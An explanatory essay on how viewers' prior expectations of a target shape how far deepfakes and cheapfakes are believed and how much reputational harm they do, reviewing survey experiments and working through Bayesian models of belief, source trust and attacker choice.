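# Why synthetic media harms some targets more than others: the role of audiences' prior expectations

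## What is synthetic media, and what do audiences expect of its targets?

Synthetic media is video, audio or images that people make or alter with AI. Much of it is harmless, and much of it is not meant to fool anyone. But when someone passes it off as real, it can harm those it shows, above all politicians, but also private individuals, social groups and institutions. Researchers have mostly asked whether viewers can tell such material from genuine footage. Another question is how far viewers' existing opinions of the person shown determine who is harmed.

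In an invented case, a twenty-second video shows a member of parliament at a private dinner, laughing and calling pensioners a drain on the country. He never said it. Three people see the video. One has followed him for years, thinks he is a snob, and finds the remark typical. Another knows him for his two decades of work on pensions and finds it unthinkable, and the third has never heard of him.

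All three viewers see the same video, but they differ in their *prior expectation*, or prior, which is how likely each of them thought it was, before watching, that this man would say such a thing. The viewer who doesn't know his career also has a prior, based on their view of politicians in general, or of men of his age and party. Such viewers are probably more common than people who follow politics suppose. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) asked 802 Austrians to sort six German women in public life by occupation, and 16.5% did not identify Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as a politician.

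### Deepfakes, cheapfakes, and how little they cost

The member of parliament is the *target* of the video, meaning the person, group or institution that a fake depicts and may harm. A fake, here, is synthetic or edited media that someone presents as real. A *deepfake* is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. A *cheapfake* misleads through ordinary editing, such as cutting or slowing footage, without AI. Paris and Donovan coined the term "cheap fake" in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* to make the point that successful deception has never required advanced technology, and they also apply it to lookalikes and relabelled old footage. The standard example is footage of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which someone slowed down so that she seemed drunk. According to Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake*, one such video went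 viral in May 2019 and another appeared in August 2020.

The two techniques are getting hard to tell apart because producers now mix generated parts with classical editing and compression, as Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*. Their working definition asks whether the result is realistic enough to give a credible false impression of who did what, when or where, and whether AI materially helped to make it. Some cases are still hard to classify. In September 2026 Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee for a Texas seat in the US Senate, released an advertisement in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, delivers remarks Talarico had really made. A fake of this sort starts very close to what the audience already knows about its target, although Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*,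 reported that the advertisement altered some of the wording and left out some of the context.

Making a convincing fake takes little skill. In *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) had a first-year undergraduate make deepfakes of Irish politicians, which he did quickly with tools he found online. The tools have improved since. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) generated 2,420 five-second clips of people speaking in public, using four commercial systems rented through one paid website and three open-source ones. The fastest open-source system needed about three minutes per clip on one data-centre graphics processor. Student volunteers correctly identified 52.6% of the synthetic clips and 76.0% of the real ones. For one open-source system, which animates the first frame of a real video, they identified only 25.2% of the fakes. They also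 called 24.0% of the real clips fake, so that system's clips looked about as real to them as genuine footage.

Other studies report similar figures. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 Americans judged everyday scenes correctly 62.5% of the time. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 people viewed clips of history, film and nature and judged 60% of them correctly, but only 43% of those generated from a text description alone. These tests measure the quality of the forgery. Shykula and colleagues and Xue and colleagues both removed the sound, so their viewers could not compare what someone said with that person's reputation.

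In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) classified 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election. Only 11.6% were both realistic and negative, while more than three quarters were openly unreal, with candidates shown as superheroes or film villains. The question of who suffers when a fake passes for real therefore concerns a minority of political deepfakes, though these are the ones people usually have in mind when they worry about the technology.

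### Plausible, realistic, welcome

*Plausibility* is how well a fake's content fits the viewer's prior expectations, regardless of how real the fake looks or sounds. A flawless video of a lifelong pacifist calling for war is realistic but implausible. A crackling, badly cut recording of a minister insulting someone is still plausible if the minister is notoriously rude.

In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) had a visual-effects specialist build three deepfakes of Pelosi from the same real footage, with the same background and tone of voice, changing only the script. In one, she says that Republicans and Democrats should come closer together, which resembles things she had said. In the others, she attacks her own party or praises the opposing one. Participants rated the videos as similar in quality, so any difference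 in their reactions should come from the words.

Viewers do not fully separate a video's technical quality from the plausibility of what is said in it. Among participants' reasons for doubt, an artificial or manipulated look came up far more often with the implausible scripts (41.8%) than with the plausible one (15.6%), although the underlying footage was the same. People who cannot believe the words seem to start looking for faults in the lip movements, which makes it hard to use "it looked fake" as a pure measure of technical quality.

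*Congeniality* is how much a viewer would like the content to be true, which is easy to confuse with how much the viewer expects it. An opponent of the member of parliament may long for a recording like the pensioner video and still think him far too careful to say such a thing. One of his own canvassers, who has heard him after a few drinks, may dread the clip but believe it at once because it fits what they expect of him.

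In ordinary life, people tend to expect the worst of those they dislike, so what they expect and what they would welcome often coincide. *The First Week I Fell for Political Deepfakes Twice*, a post on the blog Justice Everywhere, describes how its writer briefly believed a fake photograph of JD Vance, the US vice-president, yelling at a woman who looked from behind like his wife. The writer expected such a scene because rumours of friction in the marriage were already circulating, and welcomed it because of a low opinion of Vance. Either would explain the mistake, and the writer mentions both. To learn which matters, an experimenter needs viewers whose expectations and wishes conflict, such as Republicans watching Pelosi praise Republicans.

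### Four outcomes

Suppose a million people have watched the pensioner video. Researchers have several ways of assessing its effects, and they often discuss the results as if they were the same.

*Credibility* is how authentic and believable viewers judge a piece of media to be. Weikmann and colleagues measured it by asking how far a post was "factually correct" and "authentic". A *misperception* is a false factual belief that a viewer holds after seeing a fake. The fakes in the same experiment contained the claim that von der Leyen favours Christian refugees, and the researchers asked participants whether she does. *Reputational damage* is the fall in a target's ratings, trust or votes that a fake causes, whether or not viewers believe the fake. The researchers measured it by asking how honest, fair, friendly and corrupt participants considered von der Leyen. A fake can also harm the target's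 life, for example through threats, a lost job or a party dropping its candidate. The experiment did not measure this harm, which would be hard to measure by surveying viewers.

A finding about one of these outcomes does not establish the others. The viewer who finds the insult typical may judge the video credible and think no worse of the politician, because he had assumed as much for years. The viewer who finds it unthinkable may call the video a forgery and still like the politician slightly less. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports that a fake can lower support for its target even when viewers doubt it. Someone else may believe that the dinner took place as shown but not mind because she agrees with the remark, so she has a misperception but the politician's reputation is not damaged.

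Harm in the target's life is also separate because surveys measure average effects, while a single person can send a death threat. An employer may dismiss a teacher over a fake without believing it, for fear that parents will. A clip with an average effect near zero could therefore ruin someone. A clip that lowers a senator's poll numbers by a few points may not change the senator's daily life.

### How the experiments work

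Most of the evidence on these questions comes from survey experiments, and the one by Weikmann and colleagues is a good example. Participants answered background questions, checked that their sound worked, and then saw one of four randomly assigned versions of a Facebook post. The first version held a genuine interview in which von der Leyen talks about Christian values. The second put a false caption on the same clip. The third, a cheapfake, added sound from other interviews. The fourth, a deepfake, used a voice imitator and a phone app that changed von der Leyen's lip movements. Participants then gave ratings, mostly on seven-point scales. In the *debriefing* at the end, the researchers showed everyone the real video and had them declare that they understood she never made the statement attributed to her.

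Researchers assign viewers to clips at random, so the groups should start out with about the same average opinion of von der Leyen, and a clear difference afterwards should be caused by the clip. The genuine interview is the control, because simply watching her talk for half a minute might please some people and irritate others. The effect of a fake is the difference between its viewers' ratings and those of the control group. Viewers of the genuine clip rated her integrity 4.06 out of 7 and viewers of the deepfake rated it 3.54, so the deepfake lowered her rating by about half a point.

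The cheapfake in this experiment shows the risk of relying on a single measure. Its viewers agreed more strongly with the false claim about refugees than the control group did (4.25 against 3.47). They also rated her integrity lower than the control group did, at 3.75, but that difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Researchers who had asked only about her integrity might have concluded that the cheapfake was harmless.

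Asking people whether a story is fake is a problem because the question itself suggests that it might be. Murphy and colleagues placed a fabricated story between two true ones and, at the end, asked participants which they thought were fake. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 76% to 78% picked out the fabricated story, depending on which one they had seen, but 33% also picked a true one. To avoid prompting suspicion, Hameleers and colleagues never mentioned credibility. They asked participants to write down their thoughts about the video and sorted the answers afterwards.

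Nearly all of this work has the same limits. Participants have to watch the clip, whereas people on a real feed may scroll past it, or see it only because a friend who loathes the target sent it. Participants also usually see just one or two fakes, once, while real rumours come back through many channels. Finally, the studies use few targets. Hameleers and colleagues used one politician, as did Weikmann and colleagues. Murphy and colleagues used two, and the fakes lowered people's wish to vote for Simon Harris, a government politician, but not for the opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald. Because the two politicians appeared in different stories, we cannot tell whether the politician or the story made the difference.

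Debriefing also means that hardly anyone can observe how a false belief affects a target after months without correction. Researchers clearly still owe it to participants, and Murphy and colleagues confirmed in a follow-up with 300 people that their debriefing worked.

The clips in these studies are also old. Hameleers and colleagues collected their data in July 2022. Weikmann and colleagues collected theirs in spring 2023 and describe their deepfake as decent but not flawless. Deepfakes in 2026 have far fewer flaws for viewers to notice. It is hard to be sure how this affects the findings, but if viewers can no longer spot a forgery by its flaws, their expectations of the target are a large part of what they have left to judge by.

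### The claim under test

The claim is that the harm a fake does depends on how well it fits what its audience already expects of the target. Hameleers and colleagues defend a version of this claim about whether audiences believe a fake. They argue that, to be believed, a deepfake must not stray from a politician's familiar positions beyond "a plausible threshold", and they expect this to hold however good the technology becomes. If they are right, the common fear that deepfakes can convincingly make anyone say anything is mistaken.

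It would also mean that some people are much better protected than others. A politician known for contempt would be more vulnerable to the pensioner video than a colleague whose long record on pensions offers protection, at least on that subject. Members of a stereotyped group would be most vulnerable to fakes that match the stereotype. Private individuals among them would be even more vulnerable, because strangers would have only the stereotype to judge the clip by. An institution that half the country distrusts would be easier to frame than one that nearly everybody trusts.

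All of this assumes that a video does more harm when viewers believe it more readily, and that assumption needs an argument. The viewers who accept the pensioner video most readily may be those who already respected the man least, so their opinion of him has less room to fall. The largest fall might come from a viewer who had thought well of him and was unexpectedly convinced. Which of these effects is larger depends on how much a recording should change the beliefs of a viewer who starts from a given prior.

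## How should prior expectations change the damage a fake does?

Bayes' rule is the standard rule in probability theory for how far new evidence should change a belief. It describes an ideal reasoner, and real viewers often reason less well. But viewers who reason well from different prior expectations can still reach different conclusions, which may look like bias. It is therefore hard to identify actual bias without first working out how an ideal reasoner would respond.

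Suppose the viewer who has never heard of the member of parliament thinks that 24 in 100 politicians like him would make the pensioner remark at a private dinner. On that estimate, 240 out of 1,000 such politicians would make the remark and 760 wouldn't. Suppose also that a recording surfaces for one in ten of those who made it, and that somebody produces a convincing fake of one in a hundred of those who didn't. That gives 24 genuine recordings and seven or eight fakes, which the viewer cannot tell apart by looking. About 76% of the recordings are genuine, so a viewer who sees one should be about 76% sure that the man said it.

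In symbols, p is the prior, and R is the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable it is that such a recording would appear if the event happened than if it did not. Here R is 10, because one in ten is ten times one in a hundred. Genuine recordings then turn up in proportion to pR and fakes in proportion to 1 − p, so the new belief is

pR / (pR + 1 − p).

Only the ratio of the two chances matters. If recordings surfaced for one guilty politician in a thousand, and forgers faked recordings of one innocent politician in ten thousand, R would still be 10 and the viewer should still end up at 76%. These numbers are illustrative, as are all the priors, ratios and losses in the examples below.

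### Where a fake moves belief most

The rise in belief is the new belief minus the prior, which simplifies to p(1 − p)(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1)). This is zero when p is 0 or 1, so nothing can move a viewer who is already certain. The rise is largest where the new belief climbs exactly as fast as the prior does, which means where the slope R / (1 + p(R − 1))² equals 1. Solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + √R).

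With R = 10, belief shifts most from a prior of 24%, so the video moves the stranger in the example more than any other viewer. For any R, the largest shift is from p to 1 − p, so here belief rises from 24% to 76%.

The other two viewers move much less. The one who knows the man's work on pensions might start at 1% and should end at 9%, a ninefold increase that still leaves this viewer thinking the video is almost certainly fake. The one who finds the remark typical might start at 90% and can only rise to 99%. By comparison, someone who starts at 50% rises to 91%.

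The same curve applies to medical screening tests, where the prior is the share of people who have a disease and R is how many times likelier a positive result is in people who have it than in people who don't. Balayla (2020), in *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves*, calculated the share below which a positive result rapidly becomes less reliable. The formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + √R). For a coronavirus swab that detects 95% of infections and wrongly flags 1% of uninfected people, R is 95 and the threshold is 9.3%. If only one person in a thousand is infected, someone who tests positive has a less than 9% chance of being infected. A politician has the same kind of protection against even a very good fake if viewers think them almost incapable of making the remark.

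Brody (2022), in *Noise, fake news, and tenacious Bayesians*, examines people who are nearly certain of a view and hardly move even as evidence against it keeps arriving. In Brody's model, the time someone typically needs to settle a question is inversely proportional to their initial uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), where p is the probability they start with. A viewer who starts at 1% needs about 25 times as long as one who starts at 50%. An extreme prior is therefore enough to produce what looks like a refusal to listen. Repeated disinformation can still weaken this resistance. In one of Brody's examples, a single piece raises belief in the wrong option tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, which is too little to affect a decision, but a steady stream of such pieces would add up.

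### Why common fakes weaken every recording

Of the two chances that determine R, generative AI has mostly changed the chance of a convincing recording appearing when the claim is false. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) makes this argument about scientific results, but it also applies to recordings. The paper argues that genuine results nearly always look convincing, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often a convincing result appears when the claim is false. Once that happens nearly as often as when the claim is true, R is close to 1 and the result should barely change anyone's mind.

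Most private dinners go unfilmed, so a real remark made at one is unlikely to surface on video. AI has hardly changed that likelihood, but it has made convincing footage of things that never happened far easier to produce. A viewer who knows this should treat any video, even a flawless one, as weaker evidence than before.

Many viewers don't know the true R, so they update their beliefs using the R they assume. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the gap between the evidence people think they have and the evidence they actually have "phantom evidence". Someone who believes that only a film studio could fake the pensioner video might assume an R of 100 when the right value is 3. With a prior of 1%, that viewer ends at 50% instead of 3%.

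A calculation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an idea of how fast R could fall. It assumes a detector that catches 70% of fake political recordings and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If one recording in ten is synthetic, 97% of those that pass the detector are genuine. If three in ten are synthetic, 88% are. The odds that a recording that passes is genuine therefore fall from about 28 to 1 to about 7 to 1. If the additional fakes show the same sorts of things as the earlier ones, R for any given clip falls by the same factor, so an R of 10 would become about 2.6. The inputs are assumptions, and the calculation does not account for who is in a recording. According to the book, most voters also do not seem to update their beliefs in this way.

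The table compares R = 10 with R = 3, which might suit viewers who know that fakes are common.

| Prior | New belief, R = 10 | New belief, R = 3 | Share of the rise that distrust removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 3% | 76% |
| 24% | 76% | 49% | 53% |
| 50% | 91% | 75% | 39% |
| 90% | 99% | 96% | 28% |

General distrust lowers belief in every fake, but proportionally it helps targets whom nobody suspected the most. It removes about three quarters of the rise in belief for a viewer who starts at 1%, and little more than a quarter for one who starts at 90%. In percentage points, the reduction is largest in the middle of the range, where a viewer who starts at 24% ends up 27 points lower than they would without that distrust.

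Once the public has learned to distrust video, that distrust protects the pensions campaigner from fakes quite well but the notorious snob rather badly. The same reasoning applies to genuine recordings, so a guilty politician with a good reputation also benefits from the distrust.

### From belief to damage

Belief is only half of the calculation, because viewers differ in how much they would mind. Let D be how much worse a viewer would rate the target if the event were real. A viewer who is unsure should give a rating somewhere between the two, lower by D multiplied by the probability that the event happened. When the fake raises that probability, the rating falls by

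damage = (new belief − prior) × D.

Suppose two viewers rate the member of parliament from 0 to 10, and R is 10. A supporter has a prior of 5% that the remark is real but would take 6 points off the rating if it were. The video raises the supporter's belief to 34%, so the damage is about 1.8 points. An opponent has a prior of 50% and would take off only 1 point, partly because their rating is already near the bottom of the scale. The opponent's belief rises to 91%, so the damage is about 0.4 points.

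The video damages the politician far less in the opponent's eyes, even though the opponent believes it far more. At 34%, the supporter still thinks the video is probably fake, and would say so in a yes-or-no survey. The survey would then show a viewer who rejected the video but thought less of the politician anyway. That reaction is rational, though it looks irrational, because a one-in-three chance that he despises pensioners is a good reason to think less of him.

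The opponent would do more damage than the supporter if the opponent took off more than about 4.3 points. The same would be true with the opponent's deduction unchanged if the supporter's prior were below about 0.8%, because the supporter's belief would then hardly move. With R = 3, the supporter's damage falls to about 0.5 and the opponent's to 0.25, so distrust also narrows the gap between them. The most exposed politician is therefore one whose supporters think well of him but aren't sure of him. A fake that circulates mainly among people who already despise its target may do less harm than its view count suggests.

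### When the content discredits the source

So far R has been the same whatever the clip shows. In practice, viewers judge a clip partly by who posted it, and judge the person who posted it partly by the clip. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes two Bayesian models of this. In the first, by Bovens and Hartmann, a source is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable, in which case its reports carry no information about the truth. Someone who says the Earth is flat is probably unreliable.

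Suppose a viewer thinks a social media account is 50% likely to be reliable. If an event happened, the account has a 75% chance of reporting it (100% if it is reliable, 50% if it is not). If the event did not happen, the chance is 25%, so R is 3. When the account posts a clip of an event the viewer thought 1% likely, belief in the clip rises to 3% and trust in the account falls from 50% to 2%. If the viewer thought the event 90% likely, belief rises to 96% and trust rises to 64%.

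This model counts a clip's implausibility only once, even though an implausible clip also discredits the account that posted it. R is 3 for both clips, and the loss of trust follows from the same calculation. That loss weakens whatever the account posts next, for which R is about 1.04 after the implausible clip and 4.6 after the plausible one. A patient forger would therefore begin with something dull and believable. Ordinary viewers may count the implausibility twice, which would make out-of-character fakes even weaker than Bayes' rule implies.

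Collins and colleagues tested these ideas with short written claims. One expected claim was that plenty to drink is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and its unexpected counterpart named valium instead. Expected claims raised the source's perceived reliability by 0.45 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while unexpected claims lowered it by 1.12. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a new sample, expected claims again raised perceived reliability, by 0.51, but unexpected claims lowered it by only 0.2, too little to distinguish from no effect.

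The carry-over to the next claim has better support. In a further experiment with 416 people, the researchers never mentioned reliability. Participants read that a source had told someone something expected or unexpected, then judged an unrelated, neutral claim by the same source. They found the neutral claim 0.64 points more convincing when the first claim had been expected. However, participants always knew who was making the claim, whereas a video forwarded through several group chats may have no visible source to discredit.

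The second model, by Olsson and Angere, allows for sources whose word is evidence for the opposite of what they claim. R is then below 1, and belief in the claim falls. Collins and colleagues also found this effect. When they attributed a claim to an unreliable source, such as a drug addict giving medical advice, people believed the claim less than before anyone had made it, by 0.72 points in one experiment and 1.73 in another. So a fake from a sufficiently distrusted account could slightly help its target.

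### When the attacker chooses the content

In the coin-toss model, an unreliable source errs at random, but a forger chooses what the fake shows. *A Bayesian Model for False Information Belief Impact* (Khajehnejad and Hajimirza, 2018) derives the best report for a sender who knows the audience's average prior but not each viewer's. Viewers end up at a weighted average of their prior and the report, so the sender has to overshoot the belief it wants them to hold. If the audience puts the politician's contempt for pensioners at 2 out of 10 and the attacker wants it at 6, the fake might have to show an 8. Khajehnejad and Hajimirza write that a sender can exaggerate more when the source is trusted or viewers are uncertain, but by their formula the sender needs to exaggerate less in those cases.

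In their model, a wilder fake always moves viewers further, because viewers treat a report as a rough measurement of the truth and never consider that someone made it up. The model therefore has no "plausible threshold" like the one Hameleers and colleagues propose. Viewers who do consider fabrication should stop following the report once fabrication becomes the better explanation.

Viewers should also consider what a forger would choose to fabricate. If forgers prefer content that people will believe, convincing fakes of typical behaviour are more common than those of untypical behaviour, and R is lower for the typical clip. Suppose R is 3 for the typical clip and 10 for the untypical one. The typical clip then raises a prior of 50% to 75%, a rise of 25 points, while the untypical clip raises a prior of 5% to 34%, a rise of 29. The less plausible clip now moves belief more, because the viewer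 wonders why anyone would invent something so unlikely. Forgers can exploit that thought, so a viewer cannot determine R from the content alone.

The same thought could be dangerous for private people. A viewer who cannot imagine why anyone would forge a video of a schoolteacher will assume a high R, so a fake will harm the teacher.

Brody argues that people who know roughly how much disinformation there is, and which way it leans, can correct for it without knowing which items are false.

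### How an attack can raise support

In mock elections, people who heard a little bad news about a candidate they liked came to like the candidate more. The usual explanation is motivated reasoning, meaning that people argue themselves towards the conclusion they want. In *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2018) asked whether a fully rational voter could react in the same way. They considered voters who think hard about an attacker's motives.

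Their *trusting voter* treats every message as honest data. They prove that negative information always lowers this voter's support for a candidate if the voter prefers candidates whose positions are closer to his or her own. Their *suspicious voter* knows that the message may come from a partisan, whom they call a pundit. The pundit privately learns something about the candidate, then publishes either that or a falsehood, whichever will push a trusting voter the way the pundit wants. Lying somewhat damages the pundit's reputation.

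How the suspicious voter should respond depends on how much they know about the pundit. If pundits tell the truth with a fixed probability and all lies are equally likely, the voter's belief should end up between the prior and the trusting voter's belief. For example, if pundits tell the truth half the time, the supporter whose belief rose from 5% to 34% after the pensioner video would go only to about 20%. A voter who knows that the pundit wants exactly the same thing can act as if the message were true, because even a lie would steer the vote towards an outcome that suits them both.

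If the pundit wants the opposite but wrongly expects voters to be trusting, the attack can raise support. The voter reasons that the pundit either really learned what the charge says or learned something else and hid it. If the voter found the charge unlikely enough beforehand, they conclude that the pundit hid something, presumably because it would have helped the candidate with this voter. The voter therefore infers that there is unpublished good news and supports the candidate more than before.

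This proof shows that the effect can occur, but it relies on strong assumptions. The voter must know the pundit's aims, and every fact about the candidate must please one of the two and displease the other. That may be roughly true of positions on abortion or military spending, but contempt for pensioners would put off voters of every party. Cohen and colleagues themselves suspect that deceptive attacks will mostly allege things that nearly all voters dislike.

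The pundit must also have learned good news about the politician that is worth hiding. This assumption fits a rival campaign with a research department better than an anonymous forger. A forger who knows nothing about the politician has no good news to hide, and a viewer who realises this should ignore the fake rather than think better of the politician.

*When to Go Negative in Political Campaigns?* (Hidir and Zhao, 2023) describes another way an attack can backfire, using a scandal that is not forged. An incumbent can release a scandal about a challenger without knowing how strong it will look. Under certain conditions, the incumbent does so only after learning privately that the challenger is probably able, since a less able one would lose anyway. Voters can therefore infer from the attack that the challenger is a serious rival. If the scandal then looks weak, they also think the challenger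 less corrupt than before. Suppose voters initially see a 30% chance that the challenger is corrupt. Suppose also that strong evidence is four times as likely against a corrupt challenger as against an honest one, and that the reverse holds for weak evidence. A strong scandal raises their estimate to 63%, and a weak one lowers it to 10%. A clumsy fake might help its target in the same way, if viewers assume that the attacker would have used real evidence had there been any to find.

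### Predictions

For any given R, a higher prior leads to a higher new belief, so viewers should rate plausible fakes as more credible than implausible ones. This prediction is the easiest to confirm but the least informative, because it would hold even at R = 1, when the fake has persuaded nobody and viewers are only reporting what they already thought. To isolate the fake's effect, experimenters need to use a control group or ask viewers what they believe before showing them the fake. The rise in belief measured this way should be largest at middling priors, for instance among people who barely know the target, and small among both firm admirers and convinced critics.

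Reputational damage should follow a different pattern from credibility. It should be largest among viewers who like the target and think the act unlikely but possible, and small among those who have long assumed the target did such things. In this model, damage comes only from a change in belief, so a fall in ratings among viewers whose belief did not rise would be evidence against the model. To test this, researchers need to ask viewers how likely they think it is that the act happened, because a viewer who answers "fake" may still have raised that estimate from 5% to 34%.

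Warnings that fakes are common should reduce belief in out-of-character fakes by a larger proportion than belief in typical ones. If warnings reduced both by the same proportion, viewers would be discounting everything they see equally instead of combining the warning with their prior expectations.

The predictions about sources are more tentative. Viewers should be more likely to believe a bold fake from an account that has previously posted plausible material. An attack should do less damage when viewers know it comes from the target's opponents. If an attack ever raises support for its target, it should do so only among viewers who found the charge nearly unthinkable and believe the attacker knows more than he has published. Cohen and colleagues suggest using mock elections to test whether messages from political opponents backfire while those from allies and neutral sources do not.

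## Are plausible fakes believed more often?

Plausible fakes probably are believed more often, and the most direct evidence is the Pelosi experiment by Hameleers and colleagues. Each of 601 Americans watched a real video of Pelosi, the plausible deepfake or one of the two implausible ones. The researchers then sorted what people had written about the deepfakes into four groups.

| What viewers wrote | Plausible deepfake | Implausible deepfakes |
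|---|---|---|
| Accepted the video as authentic | 69.6% | 38.5% |
| Doubted that it was authentic | 7.4% | 18.7% |
| Were sure that it was fake | 3.7% | 20.5% |
| Did not judge the video (for example, insulted Pelosi) | 19.3% | 22.3% |

Hameleers and colleagues report an odds ratio of 5.13 for doubting the implausible deepfakes compared with the plausible one. Odds are the share of viewers who doubted a video divided by the share who did not. If we count the doubtful and the certain together, 11.1% questioned the plausible deepfake and 39.2% the implausible ones, so the odds are about 0.12 and 0.64. The share of viewers who questioned the implausible deepfakes was about three and a half times as large, not five times.

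Viewers counted as accepting a video if they called it true or simply discussed the words as Pelosi's own. Many of them may never have wondered whether it was real, since people watch most videos without asking. Viewers responded similarly to the two implausible scripts. One was hostile to Pelosi's own side and the other was kind to her opponents, but she was unlikely to say either. About a quarter of viewers could not correctly identify their video's message at the end of the survey, and their inattention probably made the difference between the scripts look smaller than it was.

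The main weakness is that the plausible script, a call for unity, was also mild and harmless to Pelosi, while the other scripts would have caused an uproar. The experiment had no fake that was both plausible and damaging, such as Pelosi insulting a Republican, so some of the 31-point gap in acceptance may be due to how extreme the scripts were. Viewers may also assume that nobody would bother to fake a call for unity, and so trust the clip regardless of what they expected Pelosi to say.

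Hameleers and colleagues also based plausibility on Pelosi's public record rather than on each viewer's expectations, so we can't tell how far the plausible video changed anyone's view of what she would say. Despite the gap in acceptance, people who rejected the implausible videos may still have thought worse of her afterwards.

*Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) comes closer to measuring individual expectations. In that study, 204 people rated how believable they found the statements in deepfakes of President Biden. People who found the statements more believable were worse at telling fake videos from real ones. The correlation was moderate (−0.37), and the causation may be partly reversed, because people fooled by a video have a reason to find its statements believable.

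### The reasons viewers gave

Viewers who gave reasons for doubting the implausible deepfakes most often said that the words did not match Pelosi's known positions (47.1%, against 5.8% for the plausible one). One wrote, "I don't believe for a second that she would say something like this," and added that Pelosi has no respect for Donald Trump or the country and cares only about money. This viewer rejected the fake because of a low opinion of Pelosi. A bad reputation, like a good one, can protect someone from fakes that contradict it.

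The most common complaint about the plausible deepfake was that Pelosi was insincere (40.0%, against 29.6% for the implausible ones). Viewers thought she was reading a script, and one said she looked as though she was speaking "under duress". They noticed that the message did not quite suit her and concluded that she did not mean it, but few suspected a forgery. A small mismatch may therefore do little to expose a fake of a politician, because viewers can easily attribute it to political insincerity. If so, politicians known for saying whatever suits them would be easier to fake than those known for consistency, since almost nothing they said would seem out of character.

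Before the Pelosi experiment, the same three researchers ran a Dutch one with 829 participants, *They would never say anything like this!* (2024), using a single deepfake of a Dutch politician. Most people doubted it, mainly because it strayed so far from the politician's profile and earlier statements. Some pointed to unnatural mouth movements instead. With only one fake, the researchers could not tell how many people would have doubted a more typical statement, so they designed the Pelosi experiment to test this.

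### Belief by default

To explain these results, Hameleers and colleagues combine two ideas from communication research. According to Levine's *truth-default theory*, set out in 2014, people accept what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. An extreme claim, or one that conflicts with what they already know, may do so. Sundar's *realism heuristic* is the mental shortcut of trusting video more than text because video looks more like the world. Video also takes up attention that viewers could have used to think about what someone is saying.

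On this account, viewers start out believing a video, and its realism helps sustain that belief. They never look for flaws if the words fit the speaker. When the words clash with what they know, they become suspicious, examine the lips and voice, and often find something wrong. This would explain why the implausible scripts drew more complaints about technical quality.

Suspicion should then depend more on the clip than on how careful the viewer is, and the results fit this. People who said they cared a lot about accuracy were no better than others at telling a deepfake from the real video, and were slightly less likely to call any given video a deepfake.

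Truth-default theory and Bayes' rule both predict that viewers will accept plausible fakes more often, but they differ on how acceptance declines as a script becomes less plausible. If viewers become suspicious only past some threshold, as truth-default theory holds, acceptance should stay high and then drop sharply. If they weigh the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, it should fall gradually. Hameleers and colleagues write of a "threshold", but they compared one fairly plausible script with two very implausible ones and acknowledge that they tested nothing in between, so their results fit either pattern.

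Two experiments on written news give some support to the idea that a mismatch makes people think harder. Diane Jackson and Jennifer Hoewe of Purdue University published the results in *Communication Research Reports*, and Petrova (2026) describes them in *How partisan loyalty affects our ability to spot false claims*. Participants chose a news outlet from a list that labelled each one liberal or conservative. The researchers then randomly gave each person a liberal or conservative article about mask mandates or critical race theory, and every article contained false claims. When the article's slant matched the outlet, committed partisans put in little mental effort and mostly judged the article accurate. When it did not, they reported more effort, rated the article as less accurate and disagreed with it more.

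Jackson and Hoewe measured mental effort partly by asking whether the story was surprising given its source, so a high score may mostly show that readers noticed the mismatch. Every article in the experiments also contained false claims, so readers who distrusted anything unexpected would have seemed good at detecting falsehoods. Researchers need to include genuine material to tell whether a mismatch makes people more accurate or only more suspicious.

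### What politicians say and how they sound

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, argue that what a politician says matters less to viewers than how it looks and sounds. They used 32 short speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them real. They made the fakes by writing scripts, having impressionists read them, and altering the lips in real footage to match. They randomly presented each speech as a transcript, audio, video, or some combination of these, and asked people whether the politician had really said it.

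The 501 recruited participants judged 57% of transcripts correctly, little better than guessing. They judged 64% of silent videos correctly, 69% with subtitles, 81% of audio clips, and 86% of videos with sound. Another 41,313 people, who found the experiment online on their own, did worse than guessing on transcripts, at 43%, but reached 83% on videos with sound. People who saw the full deepfake were much harder to fool than those who only read the script, which is evidence against the idea that people believe a video just because it looks realistic.

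Groh and colleagues balanced their speeches so that some matched the speaker's known views and others clashed with them. If that balance holds for both the real and the fake speeches, someone who judged only by plausibility would be right about the typical real speeches and the untypical fake ones, and wrong about the rest. That person would score 50%, however firmly they relied on what they knew about the politician. A low score on transcripts therefore shows that plausibility was a poor guide to these speeches, but people may still have relied on it.

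The low score also suggests how forgers could write convincing quotations. Groh and colleagues based their scripts on pundits' claims and fact-checkers' material, and they used common tricks such as presenting a politician's former view as a current one. Readers could not tell these scripts from real quotations. The fake video that fooled the most people in one of the later experiments showed Trump talking about his "phenomenal respect for women", which sounds like things he has said in public. The real video that the fewest people believed shows Barack Obama talking to Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, near a microphone he did not know was on. These are only two clips, but they are consistent with viewers judging partly by whether a remark sounded like something the speaker would say in public.

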